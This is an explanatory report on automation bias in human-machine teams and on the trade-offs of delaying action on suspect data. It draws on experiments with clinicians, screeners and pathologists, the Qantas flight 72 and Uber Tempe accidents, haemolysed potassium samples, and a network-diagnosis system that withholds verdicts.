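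### Evidence not consulted and evidence overruled

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, the operator acts on an automated cue, or on the absence of one, without consulting evidence that contradicts it, as when a pilot shuts down the wrong engine without looking at the engine instruments. In the strong form, the operator knows about the contradictory evidence and follows the cue anyway, as when a pilot sees that the instruments contradict the checklist but assumes the checklist is right.

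The weak form may occur when people rely on an automated cue to save the effort of searching. The strong form may occur when they believe the machine is more capable than it is. Making contrary evidence easier to see could help with the weak form, but it would help less when someone has already seen the evidence and dismissed it.

Jovchevski and colleagues compare the weak form to negligence. They consider the strong form more troubling because the operator hands over a judgement they had a duty to make. However, when the data are in dispute, it can be hard to tell strong bias from good judgement, because the contrary evidence may be the part that is corrupted and the operator may be right to overrule it. For example, the second officer of the *Royal Majesty* could have been right to blame the radar, since radars do sometimes miss buoys, but he was wrong not to test that explanation.

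### Judgement under time pressure

People in a hurry see less of the evidence, so they seem likely to rely more on an automated aid. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested this with 129 members of the public. Each saw 78 pairs of photographs and decided whether both showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system, and then gave a final answer. The experimenters had told them, correctly, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

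The table shows the results. The accuracy of the first answers follows from the averages that Hua and colleagues report.

| Viewing time | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

The aid helped most when people had the least time. People also changed their answers more often when time was short, but this does not necessarily mean they trusted the aid more. Their first answers were worse, so they disagreed more often with an aid that was usually right, and had more occasions to change their answers.

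When the aid was wrong, it reduced people's accuracy by 44% of its initial level on pairs viewed for 2 seconds, 45% on those viewed for 5 seconds and 31% on those viewed for 10. The differences between these figures were not statistically significant, but the aid made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of time pressure on how often people accepted the aid's errors. An earlier version of the experiment with easier photographs produced a similar pattern, but none of its effects were significant.

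People's confidence in their first answer affected how often they switched to the aid's answer. Those who had only guessed switched in 30% of trials when the aid was right and 33% when it was wrong. Those who had been definite switched in about 7% of trials in both cases. The photographs were gone by the time the aid's verdict appeared, so participants could only compare its stated accuracy with how sure they had felt.

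Participants answered 78.9% of the pairs correctly on average, but would have scored 92.3% by always following the aid. They each made about 16 mistakes over the 78 pairs, at most six of them on pairs that the aid got wrong. The rest were on pairs that it got right, so rejecting good advice caused more mistakes than accepting bad advice. When a person has no independent evidence and the aid is much more accurate than they are, deferring to it produces better results on average, although nobody then catches its errors.

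Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, used an automated aid that was less accurate than the people it was meant to help. Forty-five novices searched X-ray images of bags for guns and knives by moving a small window across each image. One group had 5 seconds per bag and the other had 10. The aid advised them on half of the bags and was right 85% of the time, with eight false alarms and one miss in every 60 bags.

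Participants' accuracy was 90.4% under low time pressure and 83.7% under high time pressure. It was 88.3% without the aid and 86.3% with it. The reported averages imply that almost all of the loss with the aid came from empty bags, where accuracy fell from about 87% to 83%, while accuracy on bags with weapons was about 90% with or without the aid. This is consistent with the aid giving mostly false alarms and participants following some of them.

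Participants also stopped searching empty bags sooner when they had the aid, which suggests that they relied on it when it reported no threat. But Rieger and colleagues found no sign that they relied on it more under high time pressure. Earlier experiments had found this effect with tighter time limits and more reliable aids. In this experiment, participants did better alone than the aid did, so they had little reason to rely on it.

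High time pressure increased missed weapons more than false alarms. This may be partly due to the scoring, which counted a bag as called empty if the participant ran out of time. An airport could not safely use that rule and would have to hold any bag whose search was unfinished. Many data checks do follow a similar rule, though, since a system will usually keep using a reading if nobody rejects it in time.

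In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the participants were experts. Twenty-eight people trained in pathology estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. A common measure of how far advice moves a person is

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

The weight of advice is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. Suppose 22% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. A pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%, which gives a weight of (30 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 0.5. If a genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells to work, the first estimate would correctly rule the sample out, but the final one would let it through, even though the pathologist moved only halfway towards the AI's estimate.

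In about 7% of cases, an assessment that was correct by this 25% standard became incorrect when the person saw wrong AI advice. Time pressure did not make such changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Overall, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the person's own first estimate, and its influence grew under time pressure. More experienced participants relied on it less. The 7% may include some changes that the AI did not cause, because people judging the same image two weeks apart do not always give the same answer.

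Time pressure clearly makes people less accurate, and it often makes them follow an aid more. The evidence that it makes them worse at rejecting the aid's errors is weaker.

### Suspicion with and without an alert

The aids in those experiments gave a verdict every time. Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, studied a warning system that could stay silent during an attack. Thirty-two air-force officers supervised an unmanned ground vehicle in eight mission scenarios, some of which included a cyber-attack on the vehicle. An automated "sentinel" could alert the officers to a suspected attack.

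An attack together with an alert made the officers more suspicious, but an alert alone did not. When there was an alert and no attack, 95.3% of their responses were highly desirable, presumably because they could see that the vehicle was behaving normally. False alarms did little harm here, although eight scenarios may be too few for repeated false alarms to reduce compliance.

Attacks were harder for the officers to handle when the sentinel gave no alert. The officers still became more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond, but their decisions varied much more. Gay and colleagues rated 17.2% of the responses as less desirable and 21.9% as over-reliance on the system. In those cases, the lack of an alert may have reassured officers who had evidence that something was wrong.

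In the experiment, greater suspicion went with slower and worse decisions. Suspicious operators take longer partly because they search for information, and without an alert they also have to work out what kind of problem to look for. The correlation does not show that suspicion makes decisions worse, because the attacks made the vehicle behave oddly, which raised suspicion, and also made the right decision harder to find. An operator who suspected nothing might have decided quickly and continued to trust a compromised vehicle. Suspicion is useful when the operator can settle it quickly, and an alert that identifies the suspect data would help with that.

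### The hotline staff who overrode wrong scores

People can also resist wrong verdicts. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County in the United States, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a program that uses public records to give each case a risk score from 1 to 20. When the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was 18 or more, the program labelled the case for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

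The county later discovered that the program had calculated some scores from corrupted data because some database queries had wrongly returned zeros. Many of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but others were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what the staff had done, using 11,802 cases from before and after the program's introduction.

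The staff took the program into account but did not follow it blindly. Before the mandatory label was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for it. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of those that qualified. They investigated 66% of all cases that displayed the label, and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake.

The staff were even better at recognising scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The investigations supported these choices, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in this range whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

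Several things made this possible. The staff had heard the call, which the program had not used. They also had access to the county's records, which showed the correct values where the program had received zeros, and had time to read them. They had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. Finally, a screener who read a worrying family history could order an investigation without discovering the fault that had lowered the score.

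A pilot with a suspect reading usually has fewer independent records, and less time to read them, than people in the hotline study had. The pilot may have other instruments but often cannot see the raw data behind an automated verdict, and an order to climb or descend leaves only seconds to look. Participants in the face-matching experiment could not check the data either, because the photographs had disappeared by the time they saw the verdict. The hotline study is therefore weak evidence of how well people would override a machine without independent records or time to read them.

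Staff still investigated 57% of the wrongly labelled cases. Some of these probably deserved it, because a score slightly below the threshold can still indicate high risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed past decisions and could not vary the working conditions, so they could not establish which of the staff's advantages mattered most. They point out that people hired after the program was introduced might not do as well, because they would never have learned to work without it.

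### Doctors who received wrong advice

Doctors, like the hotline staff, can usually examine the evidence themselves, but wrong advice still misleads them in experiments. In a 2022–2023 trial, 457 hospital clinicians who had each patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. Advice from an ordinary AI model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

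A wrong suggestion can do more damage when people have learned to trust its source. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
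|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The table may overstate the harm, because correct suggestions probably raised the first-column figures above what the radiologists would have achieved alone.

People can follow wrong advice even when they do not think it comes from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the experimenters labelled some of it as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate under either label. Some of what researchers measure as automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to accept advice.

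Training in AI does not prevent the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the original recommendations. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

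The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations. The second group received wrong advice on only three cases, half of the total. If the groups did equally well on the other cases, the loss on those three may have been about 28 points, twice the average. But the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice made physicians do worse than they would have alone.

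The harm automation bias does in practice also depends on how often the advice is wrong. In a 2026 trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). The pathologists' diagnosis matched the AI's wrong prediction in 93 of those 120, but in 81 of the 93 their diagnosis had already been wrong without the AI. They changed from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one in only the other 12, and from an incorrect diagnosis to a correct one in 477 other readings.

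Such an accurate aid does far more good than harm. But the same figures show that pathologists rarely corrected its errors, often because they found those cases difficult too.

### Whether explanations and displayed confidence help

The trial with 457 clinicians tested whether people are better at catching wrong advice when they can see how the machine reached it. Half of the participants also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the AI. With biased advice, their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for those who saw no explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* adds that the explanations openly showed the biased models using irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

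Written explanations have produced better results, though not mainly by exposing errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The other three groups received GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

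| Format | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | Share who followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped physicians to identify and correct errors. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis alone. They may have done better partly because GPT-4 was more accurate when it produced the reasoning (80%, compared with 75% for a diagnosis alone). The step-by-step format still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for this difference, but the advantage was not significant when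 the researchers kept only the cases on which the AI was equally right or wrong in every format.

The ranked list was the most misleading format, even though doctors use such lists to keep an open mind. When the diagnosis at the top was wrong, most radiologists adopted it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also found that showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers, but its estimates are very imprecise, so it adds only weak support.

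Experiments outside medicine suggest one reason explanations often fail. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) asked 193 people to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. An aid recommended one vehicle, and its advice was correct either 65% or 90% of the time. Half of the participants also saw how the aid had adjusted its scores for hazards such as thunderstorms, so they could check whether it had missed any.

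This extra information stopped people from rejecting the less reliable aid's good advice too often, but it did not stop them from accepting the more reliable aid's rare bad advice. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people check a reliable aid less. Operators cannot spot an error from an explanation they do not read, so explanations help least with weak automation bias, where the operator has stopped looking.

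Showing operators how confident an automated aid is has had mixed results. Pharmer and colleagues tested this in a simulated task in which participants steered a ship to avoid a collision, helped by an aid that recommended a turn and was right about 87% of the time. Showing the aid's confidence in each recommendation brought no benefit. In a separate experiment, the researchers told participants beforehand that the aid considered safety, efficiency and the rules of navigation. These participants followed its advice more often, and steered more safely, than those in an earlier study. However, the earlier aid had not taken the rules into account, so people may have complied more because the new advice agreed with rules they already knew.

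*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

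The ratings were an average from three language models of different families, rather than coming from ChatGPT, so the physicians were seeing the result of a separate check. This may explain why the display helped but the ship aid's confidence in its own advice did not. A system that has accepted corrupted data can be as confident as one with sound data. But the researchers inserted the errors themselves, and other models may detect those more easily than mistakes that all language models tend to make. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the ratings from that of the general accuracy figure.

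Another option is to hide the advice when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure. One group saw every AI prediction, while the other saw none in some cases where the AI was unreliable. Withholding these predictions reduced the harm from wrong advice overall but increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses a condition that is present. Some clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, which would be an omission error.

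## What delaying the use of suspect data gains and costs

When a reading is suspect, a person or program can wait before accepting or rejecting it. A momentary error may disappear in the meantime, or better evidence may arrive. But the system still needs some input to run on during the wait.

### Four ways to wait

Some systems act on a reading only if it persists. For example, a fridge alarm that sounds only after the door has been open for a minute won't go off for brief openings. Others keep the last good value, as when a navigation app leaves the car's symbol at the tunnel entrance after losing the GPS signal. A system can also wait for a second source, much as a parent who feels a child's hot forehead checks it with a thermometer. Or it can delay the action that would normally follow, as when a sprinkler system detects smoke but waits thirty seconds before releasing water.

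| Form of delay | What the system uses meanwhile | What the wait costs |
|---|---|---|
| Require persistence | The doubtful reading, or the assumption that nothing is wrong | Any corruption takes effect until the count is complete |
| Hold the last good value | An old reading | The reading ages |
| Wait for a second source | The decision already in force | The situation may worsen before the answer comes |
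| Suspend action | The existing plan | The room left for action shrinks |

A persistence rule, which requires several readings before a program acts on them, can delay both the rejection of a sensor and the response to an obstacle. For example, a program that needs three bad readings to reject a sensor keeps using it until the third, and a program that needs three readings to treat an obstacle as real keeps driving as though the road were clear until then.

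For a held value, the possible error is easy to bound:

error from staleness ≤ fastest rate of change × age of the held value.

The harm a delay can do depends on how fast the situation is changing as well as on how long the delay lasts. If an aircraft's airspeed changes by at most 2 knots per second, a value held for 1.2 seconds is wrong by at most 2.4 knots, but one held for 30 seconds could be wrong by 60 knots. Similarly, a car at 44 miles per hour travels about 20 metres in each second that its software suspends action to check the data.

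### What a few more readings buy

Suppose a check samples a sensor ten times a second, and each sample crosses the alarm threshold with probability q, independently of the others. Let Eₙ be the average number of samples until n crossings occur in a row. The check first needs n − 1 in a row, which takes Eₙ₋₁ samples on average, and then one more sample. With probability q that sample completes the run. Otherwise the count returns to zero and the whole wait starts again, so

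Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − q)Eₙ, which gives Eₙ = (Eₙ₋₁ + 1)/q.

Starting from E₀ = 0, this works out as

Eₙ = (1 − qⁿ)/((1 − q)qⁿ).

The table applies the formula to a fault-free sensor whose readings cross the threshold 1% of the time, a sensor with an obvious fault (90%), and one with a subtle fault (30%).

| Crossings required | Mean time between false alarms | Mean time to detect an obvious fault | Mean time to detect a subtle fault |
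|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 0.11 seconds | 0.33 seconds |
| 2 | 17 minutes | 0.23 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| 3 | 28 hours | 0.37 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| 4 | 117 days | 0.52 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

Requiring three crossings instead of one makes false alarms about 10,000 times rarer. It delays detection of an obvious fault by only a quarter of a second, but delays detection of the subtle fault by nearly five seconds. A rule that counts only unbroken runs can also miss an intermittent fault entirely. If a loose connector corrupts every third reading, the sensor never produces two bad readings in a row, so the rule never rejects it. A rule that rejects a sensor when three of its last ten readings are bad would catch this fault.

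The gain also depends heavily on the readings being independent. Suppose 1% of the sound sensor's readings still cross the threshold, but gusts or electrical disturbances cause the crossings, and each crossing has a 50% chance of being followed immediately by another. Three in a row then happen about every 80 seconds on average, instead of every 28 hours. The second and third readings add little evidence because they mostly measure the same disturbance. A designer can restore independence by spacing the samples further apart than a disturbance lasts. If that requires one sample a second, three crossings take at least two seconds from first to last.

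### The theory of quickest detection

Statisticians call the general problem *quickest detection*. The readings follow one probability distribution until an unknown moment and a different one afterwards. The aim is to raise an alarm as soon as possible after the change, while keeping false alarms at least γ samples apart on average. Gary Lorden showed in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971) that when γ is large, no rule can get its worst-case average delay much below

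ln γ / I samples.

Here, I is the average evidence in one sample from a corrupted sensor. To calculate it, one divides the probability of each result under corruption by its probability for a sound sensor, takes the logarithm, and averages over the results the corrupted sensor produces.

For three crossings in a row, γ is about a million and ln γ is 13.8. The obvious fault gives I = 3.8, so the limit is about 3.6 samples. The persistence rule takes 3.7, so it can hardly be improved. With the subtle fault, I falls to 0.78 and the limit rises to about 18 samples, or 1.8 seconds, while the persistence rule needs 5.1 seconds. It is slow because a single reading below the threshold discards all the earlier evidence. The CUSUM test keeps that evidence in its running sum, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that the test is optimal by Lorden's measure if the samples are independent and the designer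 knows both distributions.

Persistence seems attractive because, with the logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 2.3/I samples to the limit, or 0.6 of a sample for the obvious fault and 3 for the subtle one. But the theory treats every sample of delay as equally harmful, and it leaves out what the system does during the wait and afterwards, which is what mattered on Qantas flight 72.

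### The 1.2-second hold on Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. Its flight control computers received the angle of attack from three air data inertial reference units. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the computers normally used the average of the angles from units 1 and 2. If either of these differed greatly from the other two angles, the computers spent 1.2 seconds using a memorised value, which FlightGlobal describes as the most recent valid one.

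Holding the last valid value for 1.2 seconds was a sensible way to deal with a spike. In cruise, an A330's angle of attack is usually 2 to 3 degrees and changes slowly in smooth air, so a value 1.2 seconds old is almost as accurate as a new one. But the computers could accept a spike as valid if it occurred after the hold ended. If the true angle is 2 degrees and they average it with a false reading of 50, they get 26, which is above the normal maximum of about 10. They then lower the nose to prevent a stall, even though the aircraft is not close to stalling.

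Unit 1 began to send spikes at 12:40:26 local time. ATSB reconstructed the next minutes from interviews and recorded data. The autopilot disconnected after two seconds, and the captain took over. Caution messages began to appear, each with a chime, and the crew heard brief stall and overspeed warnings. These contradict each other in ordinary flight, since a stall warning usually means the aircraft is too slow and an overspeed warning means it is too fast. The airspeed and altitude on the captain's display fluctuated, while the first officer's display and the standby instruments stayed steady. The captain saw no other sign of a stall or an overspeed, so he flew by the steady instruments.

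He had therefore stopped relying on unit 1 well before the upset, but the flight control computers were still using its data. The unit's fault reporting made this harder to see. It had marked the data from its inertial half, such as pitch, as invalid, and the crew received a message about that. Its air-data half, which supplied airspeed and angle of attack, kept sending spikes labelled as valid. No message at that stage suggested a problem with the flight controls.

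At 12:42:27 the nose dropped abruptly, reaching 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet in 23 seconds before it began to climb. The computers' command had lasted less than two seconds, yet it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At 12:45:08 the aircraft pitched down again, less sharply, and lost another 400 feet. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

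The false warnings continued for the rest of the flight, and the crew could not silence them. New messages kept arriving at the top of the list, so the pilots could no longer work through it. Half an hour after the first spike, the airline's maintenance staff told them by satellite phone that the messages seemed to have unit 1 in common. The staff later suggested switching off one of the flight control computers instead, which made no difference to the warnings. The crew landed at Learmonth 52 minutes after the trouble began, with unit 1 still running.

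Many of the spikes were correct values that the unit's processor had given the wrong labels, so an altitude, for example, could arrive labelled as an angle. Investigators never found out what triggered this. They considered a high-energy particle possible but had too little evidence to decide.

Airbus first changed the crew's instructions. On 15 October 2008, eight days after the accident, it told pilots to switch off both halves of a unit if the inertial half reported a fault (ATSB, 2011). New software followed, and Qantas had it on all its A330s by November 2009. The new software still averages angles 1 and 2, but it has no 1.2-second hold. It monitors whether each angle is oscillating or inconsistent, and if it finds a problem, it rejects that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. The rejected unit can no longer set off false stall warnings either.

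At the end of each hold, the old rule treated a unit that had sent many spikes in two minutes the same as one that had never sent any. Permanent rejection fixes this but makes a wrong rejection more harmful, because a sound unit stays excluded and a majority vote cannot settle a disagreement between the remaining two. On Lufthansa 1829, the flight computers rejected the only unit with a working sensor.

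The accident also does not show that holding a value is generally a bad idea. The A330 and its sister model, the A340, had flown more than 28 million hours, and this was the only known case in which the weakness changed an aircraft's path. The ATSB called the algorithm very effective. The computers used a nearly correct angle during the hold, and the harm came from the data they accepted when it ended.

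### One second in Tempe

A system can also delay acting on its own alarm. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo being tested by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence of events from the car's records.

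| Seconds before impact | What the software concluded or did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects a vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
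| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; emergency, but action suppressed |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so a person walking steadily across the road appeared as a series of new objects, several of them apparently stationary. This was similar to a persistence test whose count keeps resetting to zero.

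Uber's engineers added the one-second suppression because they feared that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed, the software delayed braking for one second. During that time it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. If the danger remained, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, provided this would prevent the collision. If braking that hard would not prevent it, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

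Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 43 miles per hour when the suppression began. The following figures are rough calculations of what braking immediately, instead of waiting that second, could have achieved.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 39 mph |
| Within the software's limits at the time | 30 to 35 mph |
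| Same maximum, but with braking allowed to build up four times as fast | About 22 mph |
| Everything the tyres and road allowed (0.92 g) | Stops at about the point of impact |

Removing only the suppression would therefore have achieved little. The software would still have calculated that the collision was unavoidable within its limits, and would have sounded the alert and begun its gradual slowdown one second sooner. The delay was harmful in combination with the limits on braking and the decision not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

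Simulations of Volvo's standard emergency braking support this reading. Uber had disabled that system while its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not rank competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, the system started to brake 1.4 seconds before the time of the actual impact, only slightly earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. In 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. The simulations came from the manufacturer and assumed perfect sensors, but a British test centre got broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy.

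Far more time had already passed by then. The car covered about 85 metres in the 4.4 seconds between detecting the woman and recognising an emergency. Uber later simulated the crash with software that kept an object's history when its classification changed and allowed for people crossing anywhere. In the simulation, the car identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. The result agrees with the timeline, but it is not independent, because Uber was testing its own software on a crash its engineers had studied closely.

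The design also relied on the operator as another source of evidence. The car gave no signal when the suppression began, so the one-second delay was useful only to an operator who was already watching the road. This operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, from about 6 seconds before the impact until about 1 second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, and its failure to guard against the complacency that reliable automation encourages. Uber had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash.

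Uber gradually shortened the suppression after the crash and then removed it. The company reported no increase in false hard braking. However, by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, down from 45, so its report does not show how many false alarms the suppression had prevented at higher speeds.

### A potassium result from a damaged blood sample

In a hospital, the wait is longer, and a doubtful reading may come with a label giving the reason for doubt. Too much potassium in the blood can stop the heart. Plasma, the liquid part of blood, normally contains about 3.5 to 5 millimoles of potassium per litre, and doctors treat a level of 6.5 as an emergency. Potassium is more than 20 times as concentrated in red blood cells as in plasma. If a narrow needle or a rough journey to the laboratory breaks some of these cells, which is called haemolysis, potassium leaks out and the reading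 rises.

Damage to a very small share of red cells can raise a potassium reading enough to matter. If red cells make up 45% of the blood and contain about 100 millimoles of potassium per litre of cells, breaking 1% of them releases 0.45 millimoles from each litre of blood into about 0.55 litres of plasma. This raises the reading by roughly 0.8 millimoles per litre. A patient whose true level is 5.7, which is high but rarely an emergency, would then appear to have a level of 6.5.

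Laboratory machines can recognise haemolysis because it turns the plasma red, and the laboratory may withhold the potassium result or attach a warning. Subtracting an estimated 0.8 from the result is risky because in some illnesses the red cells break inside the patient, and the high potassium is real. The plasma is red in either case, so staff cannot tell from its colour whether the cells broke in the patient or in the sample.

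The doctor can treat at once or take another sample. Insulin moves potassium out of the blood and into cells, but it can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and a patient whose potassium was normal all along may end up with too little. A repeat test in the central laboratory can take about an hour. A machine near the bedside takes only a few minutes, but many of these machines test whole blood and cannot detect haemolysis. Drawing the second sample through the same awkward needle may damage it in the same way, and then two high results would hardly be independent.

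Evidence on the harm from waiting is indirect. *The Frequency of Hyperkalemia and Its Significance in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Einhorn et al., 2009) used the records of about 246,000 US veterans and found that a high potassium level went with much higher odds of dying within a day. *Hyperkalemia among hospitalized patients and association between duration of hyperkalemia and outcomes* (Khanagavi et al., 2014) linked a longer period of high potassium to more deaths in hospital. Sicker patients tend to have high potassium for longer, though, so neither result shows how many deaths faster treatment would prevent. Neither study measured the effect of repeating a haemolysed sample. The results are good reasons to do the second test quickly, but they don't show whether a 20-minute wait is safe.

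A heart tracing helps because broken cells in a tube cannot affect it. If it shows the changes typical of high potassium, the doctor has reason to treat without waiting for a repeat sample. A normal tracing is weaker evidence, since some patients with dangerous potassium levels have normal tracings. The doctor can also give calcium, which protects the heart for a while without lowering the potassium level, so the repeat sample will still show what the level was. After insulin, which lowers potassium, a normal result could mean either that the first reading was false or that the treatment had worked.

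### Withholding action when measurements are missing

Computer networks have the same problem on a much larger scale. *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) describes CoreSec, a program that looks for the cause of network faults in Microsoft's Azure data centres. When customers lose their connections, dozens of cables and switches may show errors, most of them unrelated. An earlier program gave each piece of evidence a weight, added up the scores and reported the component with the highest total as the cause. It always reported a component, even when the network was not at fault, and was wrong in 18% to 22% of cases.

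CoreSec can withhold a diagnosis. Each source of measurements has two thresholds. A component with a measurement below the lower threshold counts as healthy, one above the upper threshold counts as faulty, and one in between gets no verdict from that source. CoreSec also ignores data older than the source's freshness window. Engineers have marked some measurements as required for diagnosing a particular kind of fault. For example, to diagnose a fault in the cable between a server and its nearest switch, CoreSec needs a recent report on whether the server still detects a signal on that cable. If the report is missing or out of date, CoreSec will not diagnose a cable fault on that evidence.

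CoreSec repeats its analysis every five minutes for up to 16 minutes. The slowest measurements largely determine this limit because they take about 13 minutes to arrive, while others arrive within seconds. Suppose three switches look faulty at first, but later data show trouble at 35 of the 48 switches connected to the same larger switch. CoreSec then identifies the larger switch as the cause, because its rule requires trouble at two-thirds or more of the connected switches. If no explanation has enough support after 16 minutes, CoreSec does not name a cause. Automatic repairs stay on hold, and an engineer receives a summary that lists the missing measurements and the partially suspected components.

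Missing or outdated measurements cause about 60% of the abstentions, and conflicting evidence causes about 39%. Gaikwad and Pandey report that false attributions fell below 1% and that abstentions fell from 10% in the first quarter of use to 1.5% in the latest six months, as engineers added new sources. Mistaken automatic repairs fell by more than 80%.

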